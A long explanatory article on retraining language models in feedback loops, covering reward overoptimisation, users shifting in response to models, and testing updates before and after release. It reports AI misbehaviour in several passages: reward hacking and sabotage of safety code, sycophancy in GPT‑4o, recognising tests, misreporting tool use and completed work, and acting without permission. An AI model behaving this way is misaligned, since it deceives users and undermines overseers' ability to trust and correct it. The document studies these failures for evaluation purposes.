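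Coste and colleagues used the same arrangement to test combinations of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. One method used the lowest of the five scores, so an answer scored well only if all five scores were high. Another used the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. Both methods reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, and with a small KL penalty they prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty twenty times as large, which made the final model considerably worse.

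An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. If the judgments favour flattery, five reward models trained on them will probably all do so too, as will the lowest of their scores.

### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also collect new judgments on the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model, as Meta does for its characters. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds. The language model was a version of Pythia with 410 million weights, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion weights stood in for the human judges.

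In each round, the current language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, then used it to train the language model with reinforcement learning. All but one of the setups had eight runs with different random seeds.

With a single round, the gold score fell sharply once the language model had moved far from its starting point, and ended up negative. When every round restarted from the original language model, the gold score by the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances, whichever judgments the reward model had learned from.

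Fresh judgments caused at least part of this gain. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked best, but by the fourth round that meant four times as much data. When the researchers sampled from every round and kept the total constant, the model did only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. The advantage of pooling therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of data.

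Pooling was also safe here because the gold model's preferences never changed. With real users, old comparisons may come from people who have left or reflect standards that no longer apply.

The gains shrank with each round, and most methods improved little after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the gold model and the small reward models. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the language model was producing kinds of answer that were not in the latest comparisons. Updating the reward model moves the point where its scores become unreliable, but further training can still reach that point.

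### Restarting or continuing

The language model's starting point in each round made a large difference, and restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When comparisons were sampled the same way, models that restarted improved in every round. Models that continued from the latest version overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with newer reward models.

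Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover partly to a loss of variety from prolonged training. This fits Ferbach and colleagues' finding that improvement depends on differences among the model's answers. If nearly all the answers share a fault, even an excellent reward model has few better answers to reinforce.

A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the previous starting point and the latest model. Results improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but the method could not fix runs that had badly overoptimised.

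When a developer restarts, the language model loses what it learned in earlier rounds, and only the reward model retains anything from them. Wolf and colleagues warn that this limits how much the language model can improve. Restarting would also be hard to combine with updates every few hours.

Continuing isn't always harmful. Ackermann and colleagues got better results over three stages when they continued training and measured the KL penalty from the latest stage. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly when continuing becomes dangerous. Both used small models and simulated judges, so the plateau after three rounds can't be used to estimate how many updates a commercial product can safely make.

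### Refreshing without new judgments

Collecting judgments for every round is expensive. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to avoid it. They use the current reward model to train the language model, then have the old and new versions answer the same requests. They then train the reward model to favor the new version's answers, assuming the update was an improvement, and use the updated reward model to guide the next update.

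The researchers applied this to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and a reward model of the same size. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT‑4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first update and 54.1% after the second. The standard iterative method reached 47.2% after three updates. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the new method scored 38.4% and the standard one scored 34.7%.

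These results show that a reward model can be kept up to date with a language model's answers without new human labels, but not that it stays close to the designers' intention. If an update makes the language model more flattering, the method labels the flattering answers as better and trains the reward model to score them higher. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the old reward model strongly favours the old answer, but a reward model that already overrates flattery would not favour the less flattering answer, so those pairs would remain. They also use the old reward model's scores to choose among saved versions of the language model, so that check has the same weakness.

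### Changes in behaviour that no criterion scores

A loop can also change behaviour that the criterion ignores. In the theory, a trait that has no effect on the score becomes more or less common if it tends to occur in high-scoring answers. In each round, the share of answers with the trait changes by

s(1 − s) × (average H with the trait − average H without it),

where s is its current share. Suppose that 60% of a chatbot's candid answers about health advise seeing a doctor, compared with 20% of its agreeable ones. Nobody scores the advice. If agreeable answers rise from 10% to 50% of the total, the share of answers that include it falls from 56% to 40%.

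Ferbach and colleagues produced this kind of side effect with their image generator. They replaced the aeroplane score with one based on the classifier's confidence in whichever of the ten classes it chose. The new score didn't target a particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven over the rounds. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, while the average score still rose before levelling off. Reference data can therefore preserve traits that nobody thought to measure, provided the reference examples have them in the right proportions.

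In language models, side effects can also arise because training changes weights that many behaviours share. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instruction data could make models with safety training more willing to answer harmful requests. Filtering out every harmful example would not prevent this, because the data contained none. The finding covers a single round of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the effect adds up over many rounds, or how much of it remains if the developer repeats the safety training each time.

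Reinforcement learning can have more serious side effects when a model learns to cheat. In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model learned to pass coding tests without properly solving the tasks. The training rewarded only passing the tests, but the model also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research. A loop that rewards a shortcut, as Cursor's did when Composer learned to issue invalid commands, might therefore change more than the behaviour it rewards. But the researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary update loop would produce the same result.

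## Allowing for users who respond to the model

The calculations in the last section mostly held the users fixed while the model changed, but real users respond to the model. Some leave if it serves them badly, others learn to phrase their requests differently, and people's tastes may shift towards the kind of answer they usually get. Each of these reactions changes the data for the next round of fine-tuning, so a developer's own updates cause some of the changes it has to keep up with.

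### Stable models and best models

*Performative Prediction* analyses where repeated retraining leads when releasing a model changes the data. A stable model is the best one for the data that results from its own release, so retraining on that data gives back the same model. It can differ from the best model overall, which is the one that would perform best if each model were tested on the data resulting from its own release.

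The paper shows this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical film service that tells viewers how likely they are to enjoy a film. If it predicts 50%, 70% of them enjoy it. Each extra point in the prediction raises that share by 0.2 points, because people who expect to like a film are slightly more likely to. Retraining raises the prediction to 70%, and 74% of viewers then enjoy the film. Further retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where 75% of viewers enjoy the film.

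That model is stable, but it doesn't have the lowest error. The error here is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, with enjoyment counted as 1 and disappointment as 0. A prediction of 75% gives an error of 0.188. A prediction of 83% gives 0.183, even though only 77% of viewers then enjoy the film. The exaggerated prediction makes viewers more alike and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

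So the best model by the developer's measure may be one that changes people in a convenient way. For example, a chatbot that made its users easier to please would score well, whatever its designers wanted. Simple retraining doesn't search for such a model, because each round takes the latest data as given. It is also much easier to confirm that a model is stable than that it is the best. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that a developer can check stability by retraining a model on its own data, but can confirm that it is the best only by knowing how users would respond to every alternative.

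Retraining reaches a stable model only if the users' response is weak enough. In the film example, each round leaves a fifth of the previous gap, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. With a stronger response, the gap may not shrink at all.

A hospital could run into this problem. Suppose patients with certain signs have a 40% risk of a complication, doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and treatment halves the risk. The first model predicts 40%, the doctors treat these patients, and only 20% have the complication. Retraining lowers the prediction to 20%, the doctors stop treating them, and the risk returns to 40%. The model keeps alternating between the two predictions, each correct for the previous group of patients. The hospital could avoid this by including the treatment in the training data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* suggests something similar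 for banks, which might take interest rates into account when predicting defaults.

### Keeping up with outside change

Users also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of shift in one formula. In round t, the data that the developer meets after releasing a model with weights θ are

D_t(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t.

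A share α of the data comes from P_t, which may change over time but doesn't respond to the model. The rest responds to the model as before. Changes in P_t also move the stable model, so the model the developer is trying to reach can now change over time.

Lee and Zrnic prove that each retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most

(1 − α)εβ/μ.

Here ε measures how far the responsive part of the data moves when the weights change, β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the training loss, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. If εβ/μ is 1 and all the data responds to the model, the distance may never shrink. The factor falls to 0.75 if a quarter of the data doesn't respond, and to 0.4 if 60% doesn't.

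Suppose the stable model moves one unit in every round. The new lag is then at most the factor times the old lag, plus one. Starting from no lag, the limits are:

| Rounds | Factor 0.75 | Factor 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 1.67 |
| Long run | 4.00 | 1.67 |

The lag's long-run limit is the movement per round divided by one minus the factor. If the stable model moved only a tenth of a unit per round, the lag would never exceed 0.4, even with the larger factor. If it jumped ten units in an unpredictable direction every round, the limit would be 40, and each new model would suit users as they were before the latest jump. Retraining can therefore keep up with slow change, but not with change that is both fast and unpredictable.

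Fast change is easier to handle if it is predictable. For example, personal use of Claude rises at weekends. A developer with similar traffic who retrained every day would serve Saturday's users with a model fitted to Friday's users. Training on whole weeks of data would avoid this.

A large share of users who don't respond to the model can help or hurt it. Lee and Zrnic simulated a credit-scoring model with 17 weights, in which some applicants adjusted their details to get a better score and others didn't respond to the model. The model did worse with a larger unresponsive group when that group changed at random each round, but better when the group stayed the same. Reference data steadies retraining in much the same way as an unchanging group.

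Some evidence on how often to retrain comes from medicine. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. It measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted than to one who wasn't. That chance averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 every three months. Change was apparently slow enough that retraining twice as often brought no benefit.

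A developer can also wait for evidence that an update is needed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, monitoring led to one full retraining and two recalibrations, which adjust the predicted risks to match the observed ones. The updated model's predictions stayed closer to the true risk than those of the original, which came to overstate it. Neither set of results shows what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions and thereby change the data for the next version, as in the hospital example.

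The exact factors don't carry over to language models. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning it forms a single bowl with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere. A language model's loss doesn't have this shape, and training doesn't find its lowest point exactly. Lee and Zrnic call their assumptions fairly restrictive, and *Performative Prediction* shows that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle even when users respond only slightly. The theory explains why the speed of change matters, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many updates a chatbot needs.

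Users' past behaviour can also keep retraining from settling. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, study populations who respond to both their own past behaviour and the current model. In one of their examples, retraining would settle if people responded only to the current model, with a strength of 0.6, because each change to the model would be 0.6 times the last. If their past behaviour also influences them with a strength of 0.6, each change is 1.2 times the last, and retraining never settles.

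Groups of users may also respond at different speeds. A programmer who uses a coding model all day may adapt to a new version within hours, while an occasional user may still be writing requests that suited last month's version. Brown and colleagues find that a developer can retrain less often by keeping each model in place until every group has caught up. The developer needs about as many releases to reach a stable result, but most of them reuse the existing model. A company that updates every five hours doesn't wait for users to catch up, so much of its data may reflect habits they formed with earlier versions.

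### Users who leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services whose users leave in proportion to how badly they are served. In each round, a group loses some users and gains others. If the leaving rate is constant, the group's size levels off at the number of newcomers per round divided by that rate. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group levels off at 20,000 users if it loses 5% of them each round, and at 5,000 if it loses 20%.

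Two such groups could start out the same size and end up supplying 80% and 20% of the training data, even though equal numbers keep joining each. The overall leaving rate would fall from 12.5% to 8%, which looks like an improvement although neither group is any happier. Retraining on the new mix would then favour the larger group even more.

In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, this happened even though the two groups started at the same size and with similar, high accuracy. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, retraining shifted the model towards the other, and after 500 rounds there was almost no data from the smaller group. The smaller group lost out because one simple model had to serve both, so improving it for one made it worse for the other.

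Departures can also make a temporary change in the mix of users permanent. In the earlier chatbot example, the criterion switches from candour to agreeableness when more than a third of requests are for advice. Suppose that 30% of newcomers want advice, everyone sends the same number of requests, and each group's leaving rate is a tenth of its disapproval rate.

| | Candid model | Agreeable model |
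|---|---|---|
| Work users who leave per round | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Advice users who leave per round | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Long-run share of advice | 27% | 53% |
| Style the criterion then selects | Candid | Agreeable |
| Overall approval | 69% | 73% |

Both models are stable because each keeps the mix of users under which the criterion selects it. A chatbot that starts out candid stays candid unless a burst of publicity brings in enough advice-seekers to push their share above a third, in which case retraining makes it agreeable. After the burst, advice falls only to 53% of requests, so the model stays agreeable. The developer would see the mix of newcomers return to what it was before the burst without the model becoming candid again, and the agreeable version would have the higher approval.

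Hashimoto and colleagues propose a training method that protects poorly served groups even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to them. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Their method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so the examples the model handles worst count most. The developer needs only a lower limit on group size. In the simulation, the method kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

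The researchers also tested the method with people. Online workers copied tweets written in either African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete tool, then said whether they would keep using it. With about 1,000 responses across ten versions of the tool, the new method raised estimated retention for the African-American English group from 70% to 85%, and retention for the other group fell only slightly. However, these estimates rely on what people said after one short task, and the researchers simulated the later rounds instead of observing them.

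The method's weakness is that it gives more weight to examples with a large loss, whether the loss comes from a neglected minority, noise or deliberate sabotage. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. A company that repeatedly updates a model on public feedback would therefore have to check who is behind the high-loss examples before giving them more influence.

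### Users who learn how to ask

People who keep using a model may change their requests to suit it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each person had at least ten attempts to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which.

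People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2. Their descriptions were also 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over the ten attempts. To find out how much the change in descriptions mattered, the researchers ran the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement, which can be credited to the model alone. The rest came from people changing what they wrote, although that estimate was less certain. Running the descriptions written for DALL-E 3 through DALL-E 2 made no measurable difference.

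This is a model-caused input shift, since the people and the task were the same in both groups. In a company's logs, it could look like the arrival of more demanding users. Rerunning last month's requests on a new model can also miss much of the benefit of an update, because users wrote those requests before adapting to the new model.

Software that rewrote the descriptions didn't replace this learning. A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT‑4 revised their descriptions without telling them. The revisions removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, apparently because they often added details or changed the meaning. Adding such a step also makes it harder for users to learn what works, and the logs must keep both versions of each request to show what the user asked for.

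The experiment covered one session with image generators that are now old, and participants could earn a bonus for good matches. It showed that people can adapt within half an hour when they have a reason to, but it did not test how far a chatbot's users adapt over months.

### Tastes that follow the model

Users' standards may change too, which is a model-caused target shift. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the theory of repeated selection. After each round of selection, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average of what the model now produces. (This β is a different quantity from the one in Lee and Zrnic's formula.)

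If users' tastes are fixed, the answer they like best eventually dominates, but if their tastes can change, an answer may become popular because it is common. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's answers are agreeable but users slightly prefer candid ones. Let u be users' preference for agreeable answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and suppose it starts at 0.45. With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(2u − 1). If u stayed at 0.45, candid answers would be in the majority after nine rounds.

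When β is 0.2, the share of agreeable answers dips to about 68% in the first two rounds, but by then users have seen so many of them that u has passed 0.5. Selection now favours agreeable answers, which makes them more common and shifts users' tastes further towards them. After nine rounds, 93% of answers are agreeable. This result is wrong by the users' original standard, but users surveyed in the ninth round would say they were content with it.

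Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any answer can end up as the only one left, with users' tastes fully matched to it. An answer is certain to take over if it starts out common enough and close enough to what users already like, and no other answer has the same features. With enough reference data, the long-run result is the same whatever the starting point.

The proof requires an impractically large share of reference data. Even when users barely distinguish between answers, reference data must make up more than five-sixths of the training set, and that share rises as users' choices become sharper. At the sharpness the researchers used in their main experiments, their formula limits users' picks to less than one ten-billionth of the data. They describe the range covered by the proof as conservative, and their experiments support that.

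In those experiments, an image generator produced 10,000 small pictures per round, and a simulated user selected 5,000 of them. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when the user initially preferred them instead. With 90% reference data, all ten classes kept close to equal shares from either starting point. Wei and colleagues also tested the small language model GPT‑2 on four categories of news. Most results come from single runs, though three repeated runs on images gave consistent results.

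The image experiments provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes, however. Preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds, 82% of the weight was still on the user's original preference. The simulated users who liked aeroplanes would have filled the training set with aeroplanes even if their tastes had never changed. The researchers varied how fast preferences moved and still saw one class take over, but the evidence that a common answer can overturn an existing preference comes from the theory.

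It is also uncertain how quickly real users' tastes change. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants changed people's opinions on the subject they were writing about, so some influence is plausible. They treat all users as having one average preference, but a real population would include newcomers who have never used the model and people who grow tired of its style. If tastes do change, the designers also have to decide whether the old or the new ones should count, and they can't settle that by measurement.

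### Separating model-caused from outside shift

A developer can't tell from a rise in personal requests alone whether its model caused the rise. The most direct way to find out is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version. If personal requests rise from 50% to 61% among users on the new version and from 50% to 56% among those kept on the old one, the update accounts for five of the 11 points and something else accounts for the other six.

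Those six points may not all be outside shift. People in the held-out group may still be adapting to the old version, or copying ideas from friends who have the new one. A chatbot's reputation also affects who joins, which would change both groups alike. Releasing the update in some countries before others would reveal more of these wider effects, but countries differ in many other ways, and there are few to compare.

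Departures alone can change a group's mix of requests, so the comparison must include everyone originally assigned to each group. The developer should also report how many people left and what they had been asking for.

In a staggered release, random groups get the update at different times, for example in the first, third and fifth weeks. A shift caused by the model should appear in each group after that group's release date, whereas an outside event, such as the start of the school year, should affect all the groups at once. The comparison ends when the last group gets the update. That may be too soon to see tastes change or dissatisfied people leave, so a small group needs to stay on the old version for longer. A company that updates several times a day can't learn much about any single version this way, but it can compare a group held back for several months with people who received every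 update.

Another approach is to switch the model's behaviour on and off. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues developed a version of this for classifiers, which sort cases into categories, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). Their method replaces the model's predictions for part of the traffic with preset ones that alternate on a fixed schedule. If cases of one kind become more common whenever the predictions favour them, the predictions are probably the cause, because outside events are unlikely to follow the same schedule.

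The researchers tested this method on artificial data and on three datasets to which they had added model-caused shift. The method detected strong effects well, and weak ones were easier to find when the periods between switches were longer. When there was no model-caused shift, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of tests, although the significance level was 1%. Detection also became harder when less of the traffic received preset predictions. Those predictions don't use what the model has learned, so every case set aside for the test may get a worse answer. A chatbot developer could instead alternate between two acceptable styles, such as shorter and longer answers, but slow changes in users' tastes would make the difference between periods harder to see.

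Lee and Zrnic use a split population to improve the model as well as to measure its effects. The developer gives half the users a model with slightly altered weights and the other half a model altered in the opposite direction, compares the results, and adjusts the model towards the better version. Because each half responds to its own version, this method searches for the best model rather than a stable one. The theoretical limit on its errors grows with the number of weights, so it would suit a few adjustable settings better than the billions of weights in a language model. As with the film service, a version can win the comparison by making its users easier to please.

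## Testing updates before and after release

Held-back groups and staggered releases take weeks to show how an update has affected users. The developer has to decide before then whether to release the update, and afterwards it needs to notice quickly if that decision was wrong. OpenAI wrongly released an update in April 2025 and published an unusually frank account of the mistake.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

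The update combined several changes to GPT‑4o, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

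The new model did well in most offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts without live users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

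OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

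In the same account, OpenAI admits that the growing use of ChatGPT for personal advice had not been a primary focus. But the criterion changed as well, so nobody can attribute the failure to the change in users alone. The account doesn't compare the four models needed to separate the two causes: one trained with the thumbs signal and one without it on requests from 2024, and the same pair on requests from 2025.

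The case is better evidence about testing. OpenAI's A/B tests include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and training had just begun to reward the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore tend to do well in the tests too. To catch a fault in what training rewards, a test has to measure something that training doesn't reward.

### Checks before release

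A developer can organise its checks in this order:

1. Run the new model on the anchor set and have reviewers compare its answers with the stored verdicts.
2. Compare the new and old models separately for each user group.
3. Replay recent traffic through the new model and look for failures.
4. Release it to a small random share of users and read some of their conversations.
5. Refuse a full release if the model misses any limit that the team wrote down beforehand.

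The separate comparison would catch a drop like the one in the earlier chatbot example, where approval among people with work tasks fell from 70% to 60% while overall approval rose. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop, a team would need about 350 rated answers to work requests from each version. If users rated only 0.6% of turns, as they did on Cider Chat, the team would need nearly 60,000 work-request turns per version. Small groups of users won't produce enough ratings in a week-long test, so reviewers have to judge a sample of the answers those users received instead.

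Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team can repeat the test on new conversations for any group that seems worse off after the update.

### Replaying recent traffic

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a model on the requests it is likely to receive. The company takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. Software searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders count the known kinds. After release, the company runs the same graders on real traffic to check its forecasts.

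In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or deceiving users about tools. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. For misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

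The simple assumption that GPT‑5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it was harder to beat. Replay's estimates were closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Replay is therefore most useful when an update has changed how often the model misbehaves, which a developer can't know in advance.

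The least accurate forecast for GPT‑5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in the conversations. They ran GPT‑5.4 on people's conversations with GPT‑5.2, then on people's conversations with GPT‑5.4 itself. They used the same test setup both times, so any difference in the results came from the conversations. If the setup had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the setup and the product.

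This is rare direct evidence, from a deployed product, of how much a change in conversations can affect a model's failure rate. The recorded conversations also contain the earlier model's answers, so the effect can't be attributed to a change in users alone. The evidence also covers neighbouring models in one series, so a change of users over several years could have a larger effect.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in service. The median variation during one model's deployment was greater than the median change between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted system prompts and other settings during deployment, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations, though a longer period would cover seasonal uses better.

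A team can also use replay to prepare for a user population it doesn't have yet. Suppose a new model fails on 0.1% of replayed work requests and 2% of replayed requests for advice. If advice is a tenth of the traffic and work requests are the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. If advice grew to half, the rate would be 1.05%. The team could decide before release whether that is acceptable. This method works only for kinds of request that already appear in the logs, and only if new requests of each kind resemble the old ones.

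Replay can miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Replay also tests one answer at a time, so it can't show how people would respond to the new model over a long conversation or several months. Finally, it depends on someone or something recognising the fault. Replay would have tested the April 2025 update on real requests for advice, but it would have revealed the flattery only if a person or a grader had been looking for it.

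A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and one advantage of replay is that models seem less able to tell that it is a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT‑5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99–100% of those from traditional tests. Test recognition may be a growing problem. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT‑6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT‑6 Astra.

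Replay is harder for models that use tools, because a test must not change real files or send real messages. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a separate model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in its assessment of GPT‑6 Astra.

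Outside auditors can't see private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better-behaved of two models only 64% of the time. An auditor could use WildChat to look for large differences between models, but not to certify that a small update is safe for today's users.

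### Rolling out an update, or refusing to

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can reach, provided that someone examines the results of each stage. The GPT‑4o update went through a small A/B test before release, but a longer test with the same measures might have produced more good ratings without revealing the flattery. Reviewers need to read conversations from the first stage, including some from each user group. If they read 3,000 random conversations and find no failures of a given kind, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of that failure is below 0.1%.

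After the rollback, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase for users to give feedback before a release. These volunteers could notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but they are likely to be experienced and enthusiastic users, so their approval wouldn't show how the model behaves with new users.

OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. In September 2026, it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said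 the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

OpenAI has therefore blocked at least one release over behaviour, including a kind it named in 2025. None of these reports links the faults to a change in users. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the decline. The decision also came when the industry was under wider pressure, after OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites without authorisation.

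The 2026 case doesn't test the hardest part of the promise, because the company's own alignment tests gave bad results. In 2025, good test results had outweighed the testers' doubts. A harder test would be an update that users liked and that did well on every measurement, but that experienced testers still distrusted.

It is also difficult to tell what standard a model must meet to be released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company held GPT‑6.1 Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that models now need a safety review before moving to each new stage. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two GPT‑6.2 models on 17 November. In passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says these models matched GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests but were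 more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra. Jain's criticisms of that model, quoted in Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), included how it told users about its work. The fault may have been milder in GPT‑6.2, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing the thresholds.

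### Random and stratified audits

After release, reviewers can keep reading random samples of conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations normally contain a serious failure, and the team wants to know if the rate doubles. In 800 conversations, it should expect about 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate. If the team investigates whenever it finds 13 or more, it has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 6% chance of a false alarm. Reading 800 conversations at five minutes each takes about 67 hours.

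Those figures apply only if the old rate is known. If the team has only estimated the old rate from another sample, the team needs about 1,800 conversations from each period. Detecting changes in rarer failures also requires reading more conversations. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 8,000 to detect, even if the old rate is known.

Random samples are poor at finding failures that affect a small group of users. Suppose a model fails in half of its conversations with 2% of users, and everyone uses it equally often. A random sample of 300 conversations will include about six with that group, and about three of those will be failures. A sample of 30 conversations drawn only from that group will include about 15 failures. Reviewers might mistake three failures in 300 conversations for ordinary errors, but they would find 15 in 30 hard to dismiss.

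The overall failure rate still has to weight each group by its share of traffic. If reviewers find 15 failures in those 30 conversations and none in the 270 from everyone else, the raw rate is 5%, but the weighted rate is only 1%.

Choosing which group to sample is the hard part. In the simulation where 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the researchers knew which users those were because they had created them. A company has to work from what it can observe, such as language, account age or conversation topic. The topics and groups that have grown most since the last audit are a good place to start, because the criterion has been tested least there. Part of every audit should still be random, since failures may occur in groups that nobody thought to separate.

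### Testing every week

If nothing changes, a team that tests every week at the 5% level still has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% by 52 and testing at that level each week would lower the risk for the whole year to about 5%. But to have the same chance of detecting a doubled failure rate within a week, reviewers would have to read more than 2,000 conversations a week instead of 800.

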